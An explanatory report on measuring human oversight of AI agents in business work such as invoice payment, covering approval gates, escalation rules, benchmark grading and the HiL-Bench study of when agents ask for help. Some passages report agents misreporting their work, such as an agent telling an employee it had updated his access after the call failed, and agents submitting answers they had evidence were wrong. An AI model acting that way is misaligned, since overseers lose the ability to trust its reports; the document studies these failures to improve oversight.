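# Measuring human oversight of AI agents in business processes, and the explanations the agents give

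## AI agents in business processes and the people who approve their actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. For example, an agent that handles invoices may open an emailed attachment, look up the supplier, choose an account in the company's books, and prepare or make the payment. Companies use agents for such work in accounting, customer service and auditing, usually with people approving or checking some of it. An approver is a person who must accept, change or reject an agent's proposed action or finished work. Whether this arrangement works depends on the agent, which cases reach the approver, what the approver notices, and whether anyone can reconstruct the decision a year later.

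Researchers often use "agent" for more than AI systems. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) count human workers as agents too, because they define an agent as something that repeatedly senses its surroundings, reasons about which action serves its goal, and acts. From here on, the word covers AI systems only. Their distinction between automation and autonomy is more useful for measurement. Automation follows a predefined sequence exactly, while an autonomous agent chooses its steps as it goes, within limits that the organisation sets. The same agent can therefore use different steps to process two invoices that look alike to a clerk, and a test that only checks for prescribed steps will miss much of what can go wrong.

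Those limits sit mostly outside the AI model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the "harness", the software around the model that supplies it with information, runs its tools, caps the number of steps and the cost, and halts it where a person has to decide. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole system as

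S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent acts (here the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank), and U the user or institution that delegates the task. Test results belong to S as a whole. A company that rewrites the agent's instructions or connects a new tool has changed H, and its old results may no longer hold even though the model is the same.

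### From an emailed invoice to a payment

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an invoice agent in the accounting software Business Central. A supplier emails an invoice, or an employee forwards one, to a mailbox that the agent monitors. The agent creates an entry for each PDF attachment, and a person (the "agent supervisor") looks at the email and the PDF. A text-recognition service then extracts the invoice data, and the agent tries to match the supplier to one the company already knows. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* lists the matching methods: exact matches on registration numbers, similarity of names and addresses, and an AI search through past transactions and the supplier list.

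If no match is good enough, the agent stops and asks the supervisor, who can tell it to create a new supplier record. The agent fills in what it can, but the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Staff usually call a new supplier's finance department to confirm its bank account before the first payment, and the block protects this old accounting precaution.

Once the supplier is settled, the agent proposes an account for each invoice line and prepares a draft. It adds a short note beside each field that needs review, giving its reason for the value. The supervisor confirms or changes the draft, and the agent turns it into a purchase invoice. Its work ends there, and it never posts an invoice to the books without human approval. It also does not match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies, so someone else has to check that the company ordered the goods. Microsoft intends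 to make some steps optional over time, depending on how the customer configures the agent, which can change when a person first sees the work.

### Where a person can stand

A person can approve an AI agent's action before it happens, take over a case when a trigger occurs, review finished work, or monitor samples. The main test of each position is whether the person can still undo what they are looking at, and how difficult or expensive that would be.

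An approval gate is a point where an agent stops until an approver decides whether it may act. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software has to pause the action, show the approver the context, record the decision and resume accordingly. A gate on every payment gives someone the chance to stop it before any money leaves, so gates are well suited to irreversible actions. They do nothing about steps the agent took earlier or details missing from the approver's screen. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Approvers also often miss errors in plain view. Gates slow the process too. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns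 that agents can stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available, and recommends timeouts that pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default.

Escalation is the handing of a case from the agent to a person. The agent can start it, and so can a rule or the person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule:

escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > B

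Here p is the estimated probability that the agent will succeed, τ (tau) is the confidence threshold, and B is the amount the agent may spend on its own. With such a rule, people don't have to review routine cases. Its main weakness is that p can be wrong. If the agent misreads an invoice with full confidence, the invoice passes the first condition, and only the other two can still stop it. The condition on irreversible actions matters so much because it applies however confident the agent is.

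Review of finished work comes after the agent has acted. This works about as well as approval in advance when the product is a draft reply or a draft ledger entry, since the reviewer can discard it. If the agent has already sent money, the reviewer can at best start a recovery. Zhu and Cai call a request for approval that follows an irreversible act "notification rather than control". Many cases fall between these two. For example, a supplier may refund an overpayment or credit it against the next invoice, so that correcting the error takes some weeks and some correspondence.

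In monitoring, a person periodically examines the logs or a sample of cases. This comes too late to correct most of the agent's errors, but it can show how often they occur, so that the company can change the threshold, the instructions or the agent's permissions. A random sample also includes cases in which the agent was confident but wrong, which escalation misses.

The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these positions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following the researchers Baum and Laux, reserves it for a person without whom the process produces no output. A person *on* the loop stands outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override its results. By that definition, a mandatory approver is part of the production process, while the person on the loop exercises oversight in the strict sense. For measurement, the label matters less than what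 the person in each position sees and can still change.

Accountants have long ordered payment controls in a similar way. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, gives priority to controls that prevent errors. For improper payments, it lists checks of identity, eligibility and documents before the payment, and reviews and recovery after it. It also tells managers to divide authorising, recording and reviewing a transaction among different people. An agent can undo that division if it may both create a supplier and pay that supplier. The blocked supplier record in Microsoft's product is a way of separating the two powers again. Human approval can have the same problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents ask their own users for approval, so the person who wants the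 work done also oversees it.

An oversight policy determines which cases or actions go to a person and which go ahead without one. Even where the law requires human oversight, a company has to settle these details. AWS proposes three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval.

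### An invented invoice agent

The example from here on is an invented company whose agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and, unlike Microsoft's, is also allowed to pay them. An invoice counts as right if the correct supplier receives the correct amount, once, and the books show it under the correct account. Working alone, the agent would get 9,400 invoices right and 600 wrong, though no real company knows its errors this exactly.

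The agent attaches a confidence score to each result, and the company's oversight policy is a single threshold on that score. Invoices that score below it go to an approver before payment, and the agent pays the rest without review.

| Route | Invoices | Right before review | Wrong before review | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the approver | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| Paid without review | 8,000 | 7,800 | 200 | 2.5% |
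| All invoices | 10,000 | 9,400 | 600 | 6% |

The threshold does useful work. A random 2,000 invoices would contain about 120 wrong ones, and these contain 400. But another 200 wrong invoices carry high confidence scores, and no approver sees them before the money goes out. The number of wrong payments at the end of the month is therefore

W = 200 + 400 × (1 − d) + 1,600 × f

where d is the share of the 400 wrong invoices that the approver catches and puts right, and f is the share of the 1,600 right invoices that the approver turns into wrong ones. A perfect approver (d = 1, f = 0) leaves 200 wrong payments. An approver who accepts everything unread leaves 600. So the company ends up with between 94% and 98% of its invoices right, provided that the approver does no damage, and no amount of care at the approver's desk can lift the result above 98%. For that the company has to change the agent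 or the policy.

This policy is looser than the published rules. Payments are hard to reverse, so the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and the top tier of AWS, if strictly applied, would both require a person to review all 10,000 invoices. The company gives up that protection to avoid 8,000 reviews a month. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the 200 wrong payments cost and how many of them the company can recover.

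### What to measure separately

People often judge an AI agent and its human approver together by a single figure, such as the share of invoices that end up correct. That figure doesn't measure how well the agent or the approver performs alone, or whether the record and explanation they leave are useful. Any of these can be good while another is bad.

Suppose the company buys from two firms with similar names, Northgate Cleaning and Northgate Catering. The cleaning firm sends an invoice, and the agent picks the caterer with low confidence. The approver sees from the bank account that the supplier is wrong and corrects it, so the payment goes to the right firm. Now suppose the software overwrites the agent's proposal with the correction and attaches the explanation "supplier matched by tax number", although the agent had used the name. The payment is still correct, but an auditor who relies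 on the record will wrongly credit the agent with a success and will not learn that it confuses similar names.

A month later the cleaning firm sends another invoice. This time the agent picks the right supplier, again with low confidence, but a hurried approver changes it to the caterer, and the company pays the wrong firm. The execution log, which is the stored record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and the approvals it received, may still show the original proposal, the change, the approver's name and the time without error.

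The agent, the approver, their combined result and the agent's explanation each need different evidence. To judge the agent alone, the company has to compare the agent's proposals with the right answers before anyone corrects the proposals. To judge the approver, it needs a queue in which it already knows which invoices are wrong. To judge the combined result, it can check the final payments and ledger entries. To judge the explanation, it has to compare the explanation with what the agent did. Zhu and Cai say that a fluent explanation verifies none of the links between a request and its outcome, and they look instead to evidence such as database fields and transaction receipts.

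### Some terms from statistics

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare different agents or two versions of the same agent. According to Microsoft, its private test of this kind covered hundreds of invoice scenarios with different suppliers, formats and line items, and compared the agent's extraction, matching and account suggestions with the work of human reviewers. The score on such a test predicts how well an agent will do at a company only to the extent that the company's invoices resemble those in the test.

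The base rate is how common something is in a group before anyone examines individual cases. The base rate of errors is 6% among all the invented company's invoices and 20% in the approver's queue. An accuracy figure given without the base rate can make a checker look better than they are. An approver who accepts the whole queue unread is right on 80% of the invoices in it, and a checker who declared all 10,000 invoices correct would be right 94% of the time without finding any errors.

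A confidence interval shows how far a sample's result may be from the true value by chance. It is unrelated to the agent's confidence score. Suppose an auditor checks a random 400 of the 8,000 unreviewed invoices and finds 10 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 2.5%, but Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 4.5%, or roughly 110 to 360 wrong payments in the month. The "95%" means that if the auditor drew many such samples, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. A sample four times as large roughly halves the interval's width. A small sample can give false reassurance because it may miss the errors entirely. If 2.5% of the invoices are wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

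Held-out cases are test cases that the company sets aside while it chooses a policy and uses only to check the chosen one. Suppose the company tries twenty thresholds on its January invoices and adopts the one that lets the fewest errors through for the same number of reviews. Part of that threshold's success is probably luck, because the company picked it for doing best on those particular invoices. A fair test uses invoices that played no part in the choice, such as those from February. If the company adjusts the threshold again after seeing the February results, those invoices have also influenced the choice, and it needs fresh cases for the next test.

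## Scoring the agent's work on business tasks

Before a company can score an agent, it has to write down a definition of success precise enough that two people checking the same case would reach the same verdict. So far, the invented company judges the agent's handling of an invoice only by the payment and the ledger entry. Most finance departments would also want to know how the agent reached that outcome.

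### Writing a definition of success

Outcome requirements concern the state of the company's systems after the agent has finished. A test program compares the database the agent left with the correct one, and it has to check for extra changes as well as missing ones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) presents a test built around the software in which companies keep customer records and requests. It describes an agent that put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The agent's reply to the customer was fine, and it had called the right tools in the right order. Only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 points instead of 155, showed the duplicate.

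Process requirements name steps that the agent must take, sometimes in a fixed order, and the execution log shows whether it took them. These requirements can fail an agent for taking a good route that the test's author never thought of. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) present Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of business tasks from which they removed every task whose checks depended on the order of tool calls. Banerjee and colleagues do impose an order in 164 of their 555 tasks. A sensible compromise is to require a step only if the company would insist on it even when the result is right, as with payment controls.

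Policy requirements are mostly prohibitions. In Banerjee and colleagues' tasks, the agent may not call certain tools, change protected records or use another customer's identifiers, and a forbidden attempt counts against it even if the software blocks the call. The same final action may comply with policy in one workflow and violate it in another, depending on the records and approvals that came before it (*LatentRiskBench*, 2026), so a grader can't judge compliance from the final action alone.

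Under an evidence requirement, the agent must cite the basis for its result. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) contains approval cases in finance, law and procurement. Its graders check the agent's decision, the rules it cites and any note of missing information against a reference answer, so an agent that rejects a contract for the wrong reason loses credit. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows each workflow to require evidence and process conditions in addition to the correct outcome.

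### A correct payment that fails the test

Suppose the invented company requires the agent to compare every invoice above $5,000 with the purchase order and the delivery record before paying it. Accountants call this check a three-way match. Northgate Cleaning sends an invoice for $6,200. The agent pays the right firm the right amount, once, and records the payment correctly, but it never opens the purchase order.

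| Requirement | What the grader looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: one payment of $6,200 to Northgate Cleaning, correct account, no other changes | Payment and ledger records | 1 |
| Process: three-way match before payment | Execution log | 0 |
| Policy: no change to supplier bank details, payment within the agent's limit | Execution log and supplier record | 1 |
| Evidence: payment note cites the invoice and supplier record | Payment note and the documents themselves | 1 |

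The usual way to combine such results is to multiply them:

Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if the agent met that requirement and 0 if it did not. Y is the product of these values, so one unmet requirement makes the whole case a failure. Here the agent missed the second requirement, so Y = 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

The payment was correct because the company had ordered the cleaning, but the agent didn't know that. It would also have paid an invoice for work nobody ordered, and the company would have lost the money. Marking the agent down is therefore justified, though it may seem harsh. The invented company's count of 9,400 invoices handled correctly is based only on outcomes, so a stricter definition could only lower it.

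*TRACE* (2026) contains a harder case. An agent handling a $45,000 invoice finds a purchase order for the same amount and concludes that the match is satisfied. But the order's procurement approval is still pending, and the supplier's record is flagged for mandatory procurement review. The agent ignores the flag because its outdated instructions apply the standard process to anything under $50,000, while current policy requires the review above $25,000. A process requirement only to match the purchase order would have let the invoice through, because the agent did perform a match.

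Multiplying the results into one score loses detail, so the separate results are worth keeping too. Banerjee and colleagues reported them for the 165 tasks that contain explicit prohibitions. Across sixteen AI systems, the agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but met all the requirements in only 66.8%, so most of the failures involved no forbidden act. A compliance rate means little without a completion rate, because an agent that does nothing breaks very few rules.

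Grading by the agent's final message alone greatly overstates success. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined this way, the overstatement was 10.5 to 11 percentage points. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts. In 81% of them, the agent had ended the conversation cleanly and had called at least one tool meant to change the database, though such calls did not always succeed. In one case, an employee with read-only access to an administration tool asked for write access. The agent tried to grant it and received an error because he already had an account there, but told him that it had updated his access.

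### How five benchmarks build and grade their tasks

The benchmarks closest to office work differ mainly in where the tasks come from and who, or what, does the grading.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in retail (115 tasks), airlines (50) and telecoms (114). The telecom tasks are built from small parts, each with one function that creates a problem (for example, the phone is in airplane mode), one that solves it, and one that tests whether it is gone. Combining these parts gave 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers took a balanced selection. A second AI model plays the customer, who can operate the phone when the agent asks. Telecom tasks are scored only on the final state. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes a retail or airline task only if the database is correct and the agent has given the customer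 the required information.

Banerjee and colleagues built CRM-Agent-Bench from five applications they had developed with practitioners and from 22 workflow families in a public Salesforce collection. Before admitting a task, they confirmed that a reference solution could reach the required result from a fresh start. Programs check the agent's actions, the details and order of those actions, and the records. An AI grader judges only what the agent told the customer, and it can't override the programs' results.

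Li and colleagues wrote 507 tasks for five settings: retail, travel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consultancy's IT and personnel desk. Each task has its own small database and a company policy, which runs to 3,684 words for travel bookings. The simulated customer opens with a fixed request and reveals further facts only when asked. A program then compares the final database with the expected one. In 30 tasks, graders also check the agent's last message for content such as a required disclosure.

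*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Professionals submit projects that took them days or weeks, reviewers screen the proposals, engineers turn them into runnable tests, and a committee of experts checks the reference answers. The most common form of grading first checks whether the work meets a basic condition, such as a file opening without errors, and then scores the quality of work that passes. Work that fails the condition gets a zero, however good the rest may be.

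In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. CoinGeek, a news site, reported in September 2025 that the best model at launch won or drew on 47% of 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts can judge qualities such as tone and layout that a program would miss. However, repeating the comparison is expensive, and an AI's report can be judged better than a professional's and still be incorrect.

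| Benchmark | Tasks in the test | Highest score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom (Barres and colleagues) | 114 | 49%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench (Banerjee and colleagues) | 555 | 83.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash | October 2026 |
| Thinkingbox-Bench (Li and colleagues) | 507 | 66.5%, Claude Opus 5 | About September 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam (Sun and colleagues) | 152 | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 with Codex | June 2026 |

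The τ²-bench figure is out of date, since the models in it are several generations old. Scores on Agents' Last Exam have also risen quickly. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, an undated leaderboard that includes models from autumn 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a pass rate of 45.9%. That version has 122 public tasks instead of 152, so the rise from 24.0% may be partly due to the change of tasks.

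On the same leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has an average score of 77.4%, which includes partial credit for work that falls short of a full pass. A company should consider both figures in light of its own process. Partial credit makes sense for a report that is three-quarters right, because an analyst can finish it, but not for a payment sent to the wrong bank account, which leaves the supplier unpaid.

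### One success or every success

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. In two successive runs of CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of the 555 tasks each time, but the result changed on 30 tasks. Researchers therefore repeat each task and report two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

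Both come from counting. Suppose an agent attempts one task n times, each time from a clean start, and succeeds c times. Now pick k of those attempts at random. The number of possible picks is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

Of these picks, C(c, k) consist entirely of successes and C(n − c, k) entirely of failures. Hence

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent solves a task in 6 of 8 trials, its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%, because C(6, 4) = 15 of the C(8, 4) = 70 possible sets of four trials contain only successes. Its pass@4 is 100%, because only two trials failed and every set of four therefore includes at least one success. An evaluator could truthfully report either figure for the same eight trials.

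If every attempt is independent and has the same true chance of success p, pass^k equals p^k. Using 6/8 as the estimate of p gives 0.75⁴, or about 32%, instead of the 21% from the counting formula. This shortcut tends to overestimate pass^k when there are few trials. Li and colleagues still use it because the counting formula gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes, and so can't separate weak agents from very weak ones. Comparing pass^k figures from two benchmarks therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

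The share of tasks an agent completes on every attempt can't be worked out from its average success rate. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts. If it had the same 66.5% chance on each task, it would pass a given task all 20 times about 0.03% of the time. It actually passed 241 of the 507 tasks (47.5%) all 20 times, because it is much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

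| Model | Success in a single attempt | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks failed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score about the same when they attempt each task once. Over repeated attempts, Kimi-K3 solves almost every task in the set at least once, but it solves very few reliably. GPT-6 Astra fails many tasks on every attempt, which is often easier for a business to manage because it can identify those kinds of task and assign them to staff.

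Pass@k is the right measure when attempts take little effort and someone can recognise a good one. For example, an employee may ask for four drafts of a letter and send the best. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists both measures for *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. People in these professions often write drafts.

An agent that pays invoices has no such choice, because every attempt moves money and a second attempt after a success is a duplicate payment. The company also repeats nearly the same task many times. If the hypothetical agent had a 94% chance of handling each invoice correctly, a supplier who bills monthly would have only about a 48% chance of a year without an error (0.94¹²). The true share of error-free suppliers would probably be higher, because errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of invoice,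 but the remaining suppliers would then have more errors each. For these reasons, pass^k is usually the figure to ask for.

### How scoring goes wrong

A low score can mean that the test is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which automated tests check the agent's code. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole benchmark must be lower, because OpenAI chose the problems with the most failures.

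The same thing can happen with invoices. If someone had based the answer key for the $45,000 invoice on the outdated procedure, an agent that noticed the flag and correctly asked procurement for a review would fail the test. The typical sign of a faulty key is that several good agents give the same "wrong" answer and an expert who looks at the case agrees with them.

Comparing agents helps to narrow the search. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 of Li and colleagues' tasks in all 20 attempts, but Kimi-K3 failed only 31 in all 20. Kimi-K3 therefore solved at least 75 of the 106 at least once, so an agent can satisfy the keys for those tasks. Tasks that no agent ever passes are a sensible place to start.

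Answer keys can also be too lenient, and nobody reports the error when they are. A simple precaution is to run an agent that does nothing and see which tasks it passes. Barres and colleagues did something similar for their telecom tasks by checking that a problem stayed unsolved until every part of the solution was in place.

Simulated customers make errors of their own. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of the conversations they checked in the original retail tasks, and critical errors in 12%. In their telecom tasks, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can claim, the figures were 16% and 6%. Even a simulated customer who makes no errors may be unrealistic. In one of Li and colleagues' conversations, a customer asks about a support ticket but says she doesn't know her own email address when the agent asks for it. The simulator has instructions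 to say it doesn't know whenever the requested fact isn't in its brief. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their customers stay cooperative, never misremember anything and never change their minds.

Reading the transcripts reveals these faults, which matter most when they affect some agents more than others. Li and colleagues used two AI models to check 19,390 customer messages for invented or contradictory statements. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 23.9% with another.

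Two people checked 120 of the messages without seeing the AI graders' verdicts. They agreed with the graders on all 60 messages that had been cleared, but on only about half of the 60 that had been flagged. Overall agreement was 78%, but every mistake was a message wrongly flagged. Experts can detect such a pattern by regrading separate samples of an AI grader's passes and failures. For payments, the sample of passes should be larger, because a wrong payment that the grader has passed will not come up again until the supplier complains. Sun and colleagues try to avoid the problem by rejecting any task that can be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks correct. Where they do need an AI grader, they give it narrow yes-or-no questions.

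Finally, even a sound benchmark may be of little use to a company if its cases differ from the company's own. Claude Opus 5 averages 83.3% on CRM-Agent-Bench and 66.5% on Thinkingbox-Bench, though both consist largely of service requests. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 68.6% of attempts at Thinkingbox-Bench's retail tasks but only 8.3% at its car-insurance tasks, so an insurer that relied on the retail figure would expect far too much of the model.

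An agent's overall score depends on the mix of cases in the test, even when every type of case appears. Suppose the invented agent gets 97% of invoices right when there is a purchase order and 85% when there is none. If three-quarters of the company's invoices have a purchase order, the agent gets 94% right overall. On a benchmark where 95% of invoices have one, it would score 96.4%. A company can see the difference by reporting results for each type of case and weighting them by its own volumes.

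Building the test from the company's own past work is better still. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 852 tasks from real workplace sessions with agents. The best combination of model and software scored 0.663 on a checked subset of 120 tasks in June 2026. The researchers published the method but kept the tasks private because the sessions contained internal company material. Keeping tasks private also helps because public tasks may end up in a model's training data, and its score then partly reflects memory. Sun and colleagues release only about a tenth of their tasks for this reason.

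### Scores without an approver

Nearly all these scores describe an agent whose work nobody in the company reviews. In a simulated-company test in *AutoDataBench* (2026), the agent is instructed to make reasonable assumptions rather than ask clarifying questions, and it is graded on the state it leaves behind. If two suppliers were called Northgate, the agent could pass such a test by guessing the right one, but it could not ask which was meant, as a careful clerk would. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* includes 100 approval tasks, but AI agents make the approval decisions. Chatrath and colleagues object that companies rarely want an agent to work unattended.

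A benchmark of outcomes would give the invented company's agent a score of 94%, whether or not its confidence scores help the approver find its errors. A second agent could also score 94% but have its errors spread evenly over high and low confidence scores. With the same number of reviews, the second agent would pay about 480 wrong invoices that no approver had seen, compared with 200 for the first.

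## Testing whether the agent hands work to a person at the right time

The invented agent gives each invoice it has processed a confidence score, and the approver sees those with low scores before payment. An agent can also stop halfway through a case and ask a person, for example, which of the two Northgates sent an invoice with no tax number. In either situation, it can guess when it should have asked, or ask when it had no need to.

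### What the two errors cost

At the invented company, the agent paid 200 wrong invoices without review (missed handovers) and sent 1,600 correct invoices to the approver (needless handovers). Suppose a review takes $5 of staff time, and a wrong payment costs $100 on average after someone has tried to recover the money and corrected the books. The missed handovers then cost $20,000 a month and the needless ones $8,000, even though there are eight times as many needless handovers.

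The 400 useful reviews cost another $2,000. With an approver who catches every error, the monthly total is $30,000. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would cost $50,000, and reviewing none would cost $60,000.

However, a review can be judged needless only in hindsight. Of the 2,000 invoices the agent sent to the approver, one in five was wrong, so paying one unreviewed would have cost $20 on average. Spending $5 on a review to avoid that is sensible, even though 1,600 of the reviews found nothing. A test that counts those 1,600 as errors would penalise the agent for caution that saves money. One way to avoid this is to test the agent on cases it can't get right without a person.

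### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They took 150 software repairs and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks, and specialists planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. Of these gaps, 42% are missing information, such as a request for the number of "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", which users would count differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

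Each gap has exactly one correct answer, which the agent can't look up or plausibly guess. This rules out common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times.

Most of the gaps appear only as the work proceeds. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions but no access to the databases, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore them. Similarly, the invoice agent learns that there are two Northgates only when it searches the supplier list.

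A second AI model plays the person who can help, using a list of the gaps and their answers. If the agent's question targets one of the gaps, the model returns the prepared answer. It replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, including questions that are too broad. According to the public leaderboard, Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents' instructions mention a knowledgeable colleague and tell them to ask when they can't resolve something themselves, so an agent that guessed was ignoring an instruction.

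Trinh and colleagues ran the tasks under three conditions:

- The task has gaps, and the agent has nobody to ask. This checks that guessing doesn't work, and the researchers kept a task only if at most 5% of attempts by their reference models passed.
- The agent receives all the missing information at the start. This shows whether it can do the work at all.
- The task has gaps, and the agent can ask.

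The agent's score with full information, minus its score when it has to ask for what is missing, shows how much worse it does when it must find the gaps, ask about them and use the answers.

### Ask-F1 and the results

The benchmark's measure of asking combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps filled / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

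Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Trinh and colleagues describe an agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

The pass rates below are pass@3 figures, so one success in three attempts is enough.

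| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
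| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Every model lost more than 50 percentage points when it had to ask for missing information. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of only one question per database task, although each task has about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 and found far more of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

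An agent that notices a problem doesn't always ask a person about it. An AI grader sorted the failures by cause and attributed 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In 8 of these, the agent had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, even though someone was available to ask. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. A company could write a rule that stops a submission when the execution log already contains evidence against it, but that rule won't catch an agent that silently drops a word from the request.

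Later models score somewhat higher. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% with an Ask-F1 of 42%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24% with an Ask-F1 of 44%. Scale AI gives margins of error of about five points for the two Claude models, so the difference between them may be due to chance. All three models have since had successors, and current agents may well do better.

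Trinh and colleagues also tried to train the skill in Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, then added the share of gaps it had found by the end of the task. They trained on 120 tasks of one kind and tested on 30 others. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose. Training only on database tasks also made the model better at asking questions in software tasks, and vice versa. The paper shows the gains only in a graph, and 30 test tasks are too few to measure their size precisely. The transfer is encouraging for companies, which rarely have thousands of examples of their own, but nobody knows yet whether it extends to invoices.

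### Where Ask-F1 misleads

Rewriting the formula in counts shows how it weighs the two errors. If each relevant question fills a different gap, then

Ask-F1 = 2F / (2F + W + M)

where F is the number of gaps filled, W the number of wasted questions and M the number of gaps missed. The case with 50 questions becomes 8 / (8 + 46 + 1), which is again 14.5%. A wasted question and a missed gap each add one to the denominator, whatever they cost in practice.

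Suppose two agents work on a batch of invoices with five gaps. Each question costs $5 of someone's time, and each missed gap leads to a $100 error.

| | Gaps filled | Wasted questions | Gaps missed | Ask-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 10 | 0 | 50% | $75 |
| Agent B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 57% | $310 |

Agent B scores higher on Ask-F1 but costs the company four times as much. If a missed gap cost only $5, as it might in a draft that someone will edit anyway, agent B would be cheaper, at $25. Trinh and colleagues didn't use equal weights in training either. In a task with four gaps, filling one earned the model 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, which is 5.5 times the penalty for a wasted question.

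A higher Ask-F1 score also doesn't always come with a higher pass rate. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed about a fifth of all tasks, although their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%. An agent that fills most of the gaps in a task still fails if even one remains.

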